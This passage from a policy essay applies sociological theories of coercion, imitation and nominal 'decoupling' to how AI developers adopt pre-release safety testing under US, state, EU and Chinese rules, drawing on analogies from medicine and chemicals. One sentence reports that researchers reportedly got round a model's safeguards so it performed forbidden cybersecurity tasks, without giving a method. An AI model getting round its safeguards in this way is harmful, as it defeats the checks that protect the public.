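*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, is the standard account of these causes. It describes three ways organisations in the same field become more alike, even when this doesn't make them more efficient.

- Coercion: an organisation changes because of pressure from another that it depends on, often the state. A factory might install pollution controls to satisfy a regulator. The pressure can also be informal, and DiMaggio and Powell include "invitations to join in collusion".
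- Imitation: an organisation that is unsure what to do copies one that seems successful. In the late nineteenth century, Japan sent officials to study the courts and police in France and the navy and postal system in Britain.
- Professional training: people who studied the same subjects and move between the same employers bring similar ideas of good practice with them.

The third route is easy to see among the people who write AI rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. It notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's code for AI developers. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of another working group on the code and co-wrote California's official report on frontier AI.

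DiMaggio and Powell warned that the routes often overlap. Still, coercion by a government and pressure from peers should leave different evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests coercion | Suggests peer pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Companies adopt after a law, order or threat | Companies adopt after their rivals do |
| Who adopts | Those the government can punish or buy from | Those that compare themselves with earlier adopters, in any country |
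| What they adopt | What officials ask for and little more | What rivals do, even if no official wants it |
| When official pressure ends | They stop | They continue while their rivals do |
| How they explain it | By citing a law or request | By citing what responsible developers do |

Cases where official pressure ends are especially informative, because a company that was only obeying has no reason to continue.

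### US testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first US testing agreements in August 2024. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the government would receive major new models from both companies before and after release. It also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reported that California legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly. This gave the companies a reason to show they could cooperate without a law.

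That threat soon passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which the agreements were supposed to build on. Both companies still kept their agreements. This is fairly good evidence that they had other reasons for signing, though both had reasons to stay on good terms with the new administration.

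Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026, twenty months after the first two. Peer pressure alone explains this timing poorly. In April, Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then briefly considered some form of government review before release, and its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The companies may have been negotiating the new agreements long before that, but the timing fits official pressure better than imitation.

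By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. The total is not a count of pre-deployment tests alone, since the agreements also cover assessments after release. It also doesn't show whether any developer changed a model as a result.

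### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency would help to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the agency's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

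Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a general-use version of the same technology. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. In return it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

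Why the government acted is disputed. One explanation is that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which let it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do the same tasks. A Council on Foreign Relations article mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

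Changing a release decision because of a test is the highest of the five levels of adoption. In this case a government overturned a release decision, but it acted after the release, apparently on a report from another company. The same department had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, which evidently did not protect Anthropic from having to withdraw them. Other developers could reasonably conclude that good relations with officials mattered more than good test results.

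### Licensing in practice

OpenAI soon received a government request too. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and blamed the government's request. Stratfor, an intelligence firm, quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

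The administration finished its voluntary framework by the start of August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August, and that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. Altman had chosen to disclose that OpenAI submitted its Astra model, and he called the review "productive". By November the administration was still refusing to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

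Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system. He makes the argument in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) and, at more length, in the center's earlier *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licence. But the government had forced one company to withdraw its models, and two weeks later a competitor limited a release when asked. Conner thinks the punishment of Anthropic made every later request an implicit threat.

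No statute requires a developer to get permission, and the order explicitly states that it creates no such requirement. OpenAI might also have agreed to a short delay without any threat, to keep a powerful customer happy. Even so, Conner's argument is convincing for the summer of 2026. OpenAI publicly said it disliked the process but followed it anyway, which is what DiMaggio and Powell would expect from coercion, whatever the programme is called. Whether the system will last is less certain, because it depends on how willing officials are to use export controls again.

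A company may also join because it expects to benefit. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, industry often accepts voluntary regulation out of self-interest, and the order may strengthen both companies and the White House. For instance, participating developers help choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The White House added another voluntary agreement on 29 September, with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It includes promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make the promises easier to check,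 but officials chose them for all six companies at once, so meeting them will provide little evidence about whether the companies influence one another.

### Duties to test and duties to disclose

A law can require a developer to test its models, to disclose what it has done, or both. A developer required only to test may not have to show the results to anyone outside government, and one required only to disclose can comply by describing weak tests.

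| Rule | Duty to test | Duty to disclose | Outside testers or auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developer must follow its own framework | Public framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Optional, but developer must disclose their role |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Optional, but developer must disclose their role |
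| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Compulsory |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer must evaluate models that pose systemic risk | Mainly to the regulator | Compulsory under the Code, with exceptions |
| China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Provider must assess a public service before launch | To the regulator | Optional |
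| US federal framework | None; developers may volunteer for government review | None | Government agencies |

SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding, though the company still chooses its tests and thresholds. Drew reported that xAI violated its own policy when it released a coding model in August 2025. A similar breach in 2026 could be illegal. However, a company that writes a demanding framework has more ways to break the law than one that writes a vague framework.

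California's SB 53 may also miss important developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. CSIS used public estimates of training compute from May 2026 and counted only three models above the compute threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. If those estimates are right, SB 53 did not then cover models from Anthropic or Google. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same criteria, but it generally requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

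*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A developer could release several models between audits, so an annual audit isn't equivalent to testing each model before release. But an auditor could find out whether the developer ran the tests it reported.

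The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose a systemic risk. It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice explains how to comply. Developers may decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, but they must still obey the Act. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe enough or they cannot find suitable experts. Both exceptions leave much to the developer's judgement. Developers send much of the evidence to the EU's AI Office rather than publishing it, so competitors learn less from it than from a system card.

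China has the most explicit pre-release test. Under its 2023 measures, a company offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard sets the pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The standard concentrates on political content, discrimination, infringement of people's rights and similar matters, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it could help make a pathogen. If a researcher counted every Chinese filing as pre-deployment testing, adoption would look nearly complete, even though a filing doesn't show that the model was tested for dangerous capabilities of this kind.

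### Did only the weak bills pass?

CSIS concludes that state bills mirroring industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. The history of individual clauses supports this. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar clause after fierce opposition. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement.

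Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, objecting that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models. SB 53's lighter duties therefore seem to explain his change of mind better than its scope does.

CSIS compared only six state bills, of which three had passed, two were pending and one, SB 1047, had failed. SB 1047 also differed from the successful bills in several ways, including duties for companies that rent out computing power, so its failure doesn't show which provision was too strong.

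Illinois's SB 315 is hard to square with the finding that laws tend to require what the industry already does, because it passed with the outside scrutiny that California and New York had dropped. External testing could be counted as ordinary practice by 2026, when five leading developers had agreements with CAISI, but if the definition of industry practice can expand to fit each new law, no law could contradict the finding. Alternatively, alarm over Mythos in April may have made legislators willing to demand more.

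MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA access for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and generally to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. Developers could deploy without waiting further if the government missed its own deadline. No leading developer had promised anything that strong, so the bill's passage would be clear evidence against the CSIS finding.

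If CSIS is broadly right, these laws caused less adoption than their timing suggests. A rule that copies what Anthropic and OpenAI already do can't explain why they started doing it. Its effect should appear among companies that had done less, and among early adopters that would otherwise have stopped.

### A legal duty that nobody enforces

Medicine shows how much a legal duty can achieve without the government imposing penalties. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completing the main measurements. A later regulation clarified the rules, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. The government can fine offenders more than $10,000 a day.

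In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (The Lancet, 2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre followed the register until September 2019 and found 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%), and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and the government had not fined anyone.

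The study had no comparison group without the law, so it cannot show how many sponsors would have reported anyway. It found that companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and that organisations running many trials complied much more often than those running few. Some offenders were probably willing to comply but lacked the staff and routines. The AI laws apply mostly to rich companies, which is a reason to expect better compliance than in medicine. But DeVito and his colleagues could identify missing results because sponsors had to register their trials. No public register lists the tests an AI developer has run, so an unreported test is much harder to notice.

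In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a developer that cares only about its payoff gains 1 by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. A fine therefore changes its choice only if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is greater than 1. If the chance is one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10. If the law is never enforced, the payoffs don't change. The law may still affect Bicchieri's norm followers by persuading them that their rivals will comply, but they are unlikely to keep believing this once they see evidence that many don't.

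The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. The fine is trivial for the largest developers, although a public prosecution might hurt them more than the fine by damaging their reputation.

### Does law complete a norm or replace it?

Finnemore and Sikkink treat written rules as an ordinary part of a norm's development, and SB 53 fits that account well. The law made safety frameworks, which companies had invented, compulsory for some of them, and it gave legal protection to insiders who report serious dangers. It also protects a careful developer from a rival that might otherwise gain by abandoning its framework.

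Law can also replace people's original motive for following a norm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine, and the number of late parents there roughly doubled and stayed high even after the centres removed the fine. Parents apparently began to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers. This is weak evidence about AI companies, but a developer could similarly come to see a small fine as the price of releasing early, or the legal minimum as all anyone can expect.

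Companies' explanations can help show whether they test out of obedience or because they think testing is worthwhile. When Altman announced the limited release of GPT-5.6, he cited the government's request, not a danger that OpenAI's tests had revealed, which suggests obedience. In September he gave a different reason, saying that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models grew more capable. A developer that ran tests no law required, or continued them after a law lapsed, would be stronger evidence that companies value testing for its own sake.

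### Testing for national security

Government testing in 2026 had a different purpose from the testing for extreme risks that Shevlane and colleagues had called for three years earlier. The June order is mainly about hacking, though it also aims to give the government and selected companies early use of powerful models to defend their own systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as part of a shift in which access to frontier AI becomes a security question rather than a matter for open politics.

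The two kinds of testing overlap. An agency that finds a model can break into hospital networks has found a danger to the public, and government specialists can examine weapons risks using classified knowledge that few private evaluators have. But other developers, researchers and customers can apply a standard that models be tested for serious dangers before release, while only officials can judge whether a developer has met a duty to show its model to the government first, particularly when the threshold for doing so is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set that threshold and to decide which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the evaluation standards.

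Secrecy also makes it harder for a norm to spread, because a confidential review doesn't count towards any rival's threshold in Granovetter's model. CAISI, which officials had recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told AP that staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought the connection might bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

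US officials have also reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The order should make little difference to safety if each tester has enough time, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to learn about a new hacking ability before any other country, even an ally. If American agencies use most of the time before a launch, UK AISI may have to test in a hurry or after release, and the public would lose a thorough check before release by the better funded of the two institutes.

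## Why organisations adopt safety practices in name only

When UK AISI has only a few days with a model, the developer can still truthfully write in its system card that a government institute tested it, even if the testers had little chance of finding anything. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between what an organisation says it does and what it actually does, and they have studied it in schools, hospitals, governments and factories since the 1970s. They have found that people often create such gaps without intending to deceive anyone.

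### Legitimacy and inspection

The theory began with Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which proposed that organisations adopt many of their formal departments, policies and procedures because society regards them as proper. Most theorists had assumed that organisations set these up to coordinate work, but researchers who studied organisations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers did not carry out decisions, and inspections were too vague to control anyone. A company with a safety department looks responsible and is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the department prevents accidents. Looking responsible brings support, money and a better chance of survival.

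The approved structure may suit the work badly, because society's rules are general and workplaces differ. An organisation could refuse the structure and lose support, or follow it rigidly and do its job worse. It could admit that the structure is for show, or promise to reform one day, but either would damage its standing now. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations usually avoid these problems by keeping the structure, letting staff work as they see fit, and not checking closely whether the two match. A close check would only create a record of the discrepancies, which is why, in their example, hospitals try to ignore information about how many patients they cure.

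The arrangement depends on trust. Managers delegate to professionals and assume they do the job properly, and colleagues overlook anomalies to save each other embarrassment. Meyer and Rowan argue that this good faith is "in no way fraudulent", because committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling, where an organisation adopts a practice in name only, to be most common where outsiders can't easily judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has produced a bad graduate. Customers soon discover whether an AI model writes good code, but they can't tell whether its developer tested thoroughly enough for an ability to help someone develop a pathogen. By this reasoning, a developer's safety tests are more likely to become a formality than its tests of coding ability. However, Meyer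 and Rowan offered illustrations rather than data, so their article doesn't show how common decoupling is.

### Policy, practice and purpose

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a 2012 paper by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, distinguishes policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation doesn't carry out its policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which it carries out the policy but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that researchers had concentrated on the first kind, though the second is more important.

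Suppose a developer promises to test whether each of its models can help someone build biological weapons. If it skips some models, its practice falls short of its policy. If it tests every model, but with questions that can't distinguish textbook knowledge from the skills an attacker needs, it keeps its promise but learns little about the danger. An auditor who compared the policy with the test records would catch the skipped models but count the poor tests as full compliance.

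Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling has become the more common form because organisations face growing pressure to do what their policies require. This form creates its own problems. When nobody can tell whether a practice works, organisations add staff and procedures to monitor it, keep reforming it, and often divert resources from their main goals. A safety team could spend so long documenting required tests that it has no time to investigate a model's unexpected behaviour.

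An observer can't tell from either gap alone what caused it. The organisation may lack the skills or money to do what it promised. It may be able to comply but never make anyone responsible. Or it may never have intended to comply, which is hypocritical adoption. The remedy depends on the cause. Training and money help an organisation that can't comply, and a deadline with a named manager may be enough for one that never assigned the work. An organisation that never meant to comply will change only if breaking the promise would leave it worse off than keeping it.

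Some large American companies may have been deliberately adopting a practice in name only when they announced share buybacks in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Companies were then under pressure to show that they could control their managers, and many announced programmes to buy back their own shares. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* (2001), found that some companies carried out these programmes while others left them largely symbolic. Some of the second group may have announced their buybacks in good faith and later needed the cash for something else.

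Interviews can help separate the causes. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. It found that companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without central coordination, some gaps between policy and practice were intentional and others emerged unplanned. A missing test is therefore weak evidence of bad faith unless we also know what managers intended.

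The people who demand a practice may be content with appearances too. Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do policymakers mean what they say?*, question the usual assumption that policymakers want more than symbolic adoption. If a minister mainly needs an announcement for a summit, a company can satisfy the minister by signing a commitment and doing little else.

### Late adopters, treaties and chemical plants

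In the 1980s and 1990s, American hospitals took up total quality management, a method in which staff continually measure and improve routine work. *Customization Or Conformity?*, by James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997), used surveys and archives covering more than 2,700 hospitals. It found that early adopters tailored the method to their needs and became more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by taking up the standard version.

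This resembles the pattern Tolbert and Zucker reported for city governments, but it adds evidence about what organisations do after they adopt. The late hospitals may have followed the standard programme conscientiously and still got less out of it, because someone else had designed it for different problems. The early hospitals may also have been better managed or had more to gain, so we can't infer that a late adopter would have done better by starting sooner.

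Human rights treaties are a harsher example. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) followed 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They counted how many of six main United Nations treaties each state had ratified and rated its repression on a five-point scale, from rare political imprisonment to terror against the whole population. Guatemala ratified its first treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six by 1992, yet its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

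Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that states that had ratified more human rights treaties were more repressive, even after allowing for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression. They suggest that a government may use ratification as a shield, because it looks respectable and the treaties give nobody the power to punish it. But they admit they can't tell this apart from cases where a government was already becoming more violent and the treaties failed to stop it. When they allowed for changes that affected all states in a given year, the relationship was about half as strong and no longer statistically significant. The evidence that ratification alone did not help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made repression worse.

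Even that conclusion depends on the ratings, which came from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. If monitors become stricter over time, a state can improve and still get the same score. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked the reports on a random sample of 15 states and found that they did not consistently contain more about torture after a state ratified the convention against it. That test would not detect a change in how severely the monitors judged the same facts. Christopher Fariss tried to correct for such a change in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) and found that states that had ratified the torture convention tended to have better records.

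Chemical companies started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The industry's favourable rating among Americans fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme, a set of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Chemical companies also had to report their toxic emissions to the US government, so their conduct is easier to measure.

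King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the programme required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for the results. For example, it required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" of no specified size, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

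King and Lenox examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a respectable label. Members did not improve faster than other firms, and in some of the analyses they improved more slowly. That difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but few firms joined or left, so there was little data for this comparison.

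The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but that figure alone doesn't show that Responsible Care succeeded. The overall pace of improvement increased after 1990 mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention towards the companies outside it. They also mention that members may have looked worse because they reported their emissions more accurately.

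King and Lenox thought that informed outsiders would have to check compliance, and the industry began to adopt outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a security programme with outside verification. Certification by outsiders became mandatory in 2005. King later wrote on the Tuck School of Business page *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, the research had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

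Later studies do not support this. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared member and non-member plants among 821 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. A plant can have a well-run management system and still pollute, so the certifiers may have confirmed that companies followed the programme without making it more effective. Companies may also have made the easy improvements before 2005, in which case certification came too late to show an effect.

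### The surgical checklist

The surgical safety checklist is perhaps the closest parallel to pre-deployment testing, because a team has to complete a set of checks before going ahead. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name, check that any antibiotics were given on time, and count the instruments before the patient leaves the room.

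*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a surgical checklist. The study compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Health authorities in many countries soon promoted or required the checklist.

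From 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical safety checklist, and they reported using it in nearly all operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced the checklist, covering more than 215,000 procedures. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

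In a commentary called *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), the surgeon Lucian Leape thought the likely explanation was that staff had not really used the checklist. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is already cutting, and the hospitals reported their own compliance. If he is right, Ontario is a large-scale case of policy–practice decoupling, and its near-perfect compliance figures were poor evidence that staff were using the checklist as intended.

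The results could also differ for reasons other than staff ticking boxes dishonestly. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, so there were fewer deaths for the checklist to prevent. Three months may be too short for a team to learn to work differently, although the first eight hospitals also changed within months, with more help. The original result may also have overestimated the benefit, because Haynes and colleagues had no control group, the hospitals had agreed to take part, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care with everything.

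The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range rules out an effect as large as the first study's, in which deaths fell by almost half, but a smaller reduction is still possible and would save many lives across a province.

A later programme in South Carolina makes Leape's explanation more plausible. Haynes and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, reported that the death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years at 14 hospitals that completed a training and support programme. At 44 other hospitals in the state, it rose slightly, from 3.50% to 3.71%. But the 14 hospitals chose to join and completed the programme, so their staff may have been unusually motivated. Only someone in the operating theatre could tell whether a team was having the conversation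 that the checklist calls for, because patient records like those used in Ontario don't show it.

### When to expect nominal adoption

These cases suggest four conditions that favour nominal adoption: joining late, vague terms, no outside monitoring and no penalty.

Late adopters face pressure that the pioneers did not, and they can copy the form of an existing practice without solving the problem that led to it. Vague terms let an organisation choose the easiest way to comply and make a breach hard to prove. Without monitoring or penalties, an organisation gets the same credit for a promise whether or not it keeps it, which attracts those with the most to hide. Economists call this adverse selection, and it could explain why dirtier companies joined Responsible Care.

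King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where operators also set up a body to police themselves. That body had fewer members, which competed less with each other, and it had the backing of a government regulator. Twice it gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the programme highly successful.

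| Case | Terms | Who checked | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights treaties | Broad, but specific on some abuses | UN committees and campaigners | None in the treaties | No clear gain from ratification alone |
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | No targets for emissions | Each company | Expulsion, never used for poor compliance | Members improved no faster |
| Surgical checklist in Ontario | Specific steps | Each hospital | Bad publicity | No significant gain |
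| Nuclear operators' programme | Set by the industry body | Industry body and regulator | Regulator could order a shutdown | Success, according to Rees |

The conditions tend to occur together, so four cases can't show which matters most. The cases do suggest that fixing one condition isn't enough. The checklist had precise terms, but each hospital checked itself. UN committees monitored the treaties but couldn't punish anyone. After 2005, outsiders certified Responsible Care, but probably against requirements that did little to reduce emissions.

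Even if all of these problems were fixed, companies might still follow the rules without achieving their purpose. A company facing a large fine wants rules it can be sure of meeting, and an inspector wants rules that are easy to check, so both will prefer a fixed list of tests. But new models develop new abilities, and a fixed list may soon miss the dangerous ones. Stricter enforcement makes this worse because it leaves good testers less free to replace outdated tests.

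The Seoul commitments set a clear deadline for publishing a safety framework, but they let each company choose its own thresholds and tests, and set no penalty for non-compliance. Evidence from other fields suggests that companies will have kept the promise to publish more reliably than the promises about how they would act.

### Whether hypocrisy helps

A false promise may still do some good. In *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), the political theorist Jon Elster described "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", drawing on the assemblies that wrote the American constitution of 1787 and the French one of 1791. Delegates who wanted to protect their own interests had to argue in public that their proposals served everybody. A proposal that fitted the speaker's interests too neatly would convince no one, so selfish delegates had to moderate their demands. They also had to stand by their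 stated principles when these became inconvenient. Similarly, an AI company that demands strict testing of its rivals' models will find it awkward to refuse the same tests for its own.

Frank Schimmelfennig, a political scientist, applied this sort of reasoning to governments in *The Community Trap* (2001). After the Cold War, several members of the European Union stood to lose subsidies or influence if poorer countries in Eastern Europe joined. But they had spent decades describing the Union as a community open to all European democracies. Supporters of enlargement held them to those words, and opponents could not object openly without discrediting themselves. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment, and it resembles the self-entrapment in the spiral model of human rights. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova argued in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement* (2003)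 that shame was not needed to explain the decision to enlarge, because existing members stood to benefit economically and politically in the long term.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also think that empty promises can eventually help. In their data, states whose citizens belonged to more international campaigning and civic organisations were less repressive, even after allowing for changes from year to year. They argue that governments made human rights a normal standard by ratifying treaties, and that campaigners then used this standard against them. But their finding does not show that membership helped more where a government had ratified, and they expect campaigners' pressure to work even on governments that had promised nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that campaigners help, but much weaker evidence that a government's promise makes their pressure more effective.

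The case against empty safety promises is that they satisfy the public and so reduce demand for real rules. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi compares international declarations on AI to a currency that loses value as a central bank prints more of it. He argues that the first declaration may focus attention on a problem, but if none is enforced, people learn to ignore them by the tenth or twentieth. Meanwhile, those most at risk from AI believe they are protected, and politicians feel less pressure to act.

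Floridi accepts voluntary rules that prepare the way for law, as decades of non-binding guidance did for the EU's data protection regulation, but objects to those that take its place. A declaration meant to lead to law should have a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding successor, duties for identifiable parties, and some monitoring or reporting. Floridi finds that the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and later summits mostly lack these features. The separate commitments that companies made in Seoul do better because they gave named companies specific duties and a deadline.

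Experiments support part of Floridi's argument. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials about regulating pollution. In all three groups, people who learned that companies had adopted a modest voluntary programme were less keen on strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments measured opinions about pollution rules rather than actual lawmaking, but they give advocates some reason to doubt that a pledge from every AI developer would be a step towards regulation.

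Both arguments may be right, since a pledge could reassure most voters while giving a few campaigners something to quote. To test whether pledges help campaigners put pressure on companies, a researcher could compare companies criticised for the same omission, some of which had promised to do better and some of which had not. If promises matter, the companies that made them should give way more often. Companies that are already willing to change are more likely to sign, so the most useful cases would be those where chance partly determined who signed, for example because a host government happened to invite some companies and not others.

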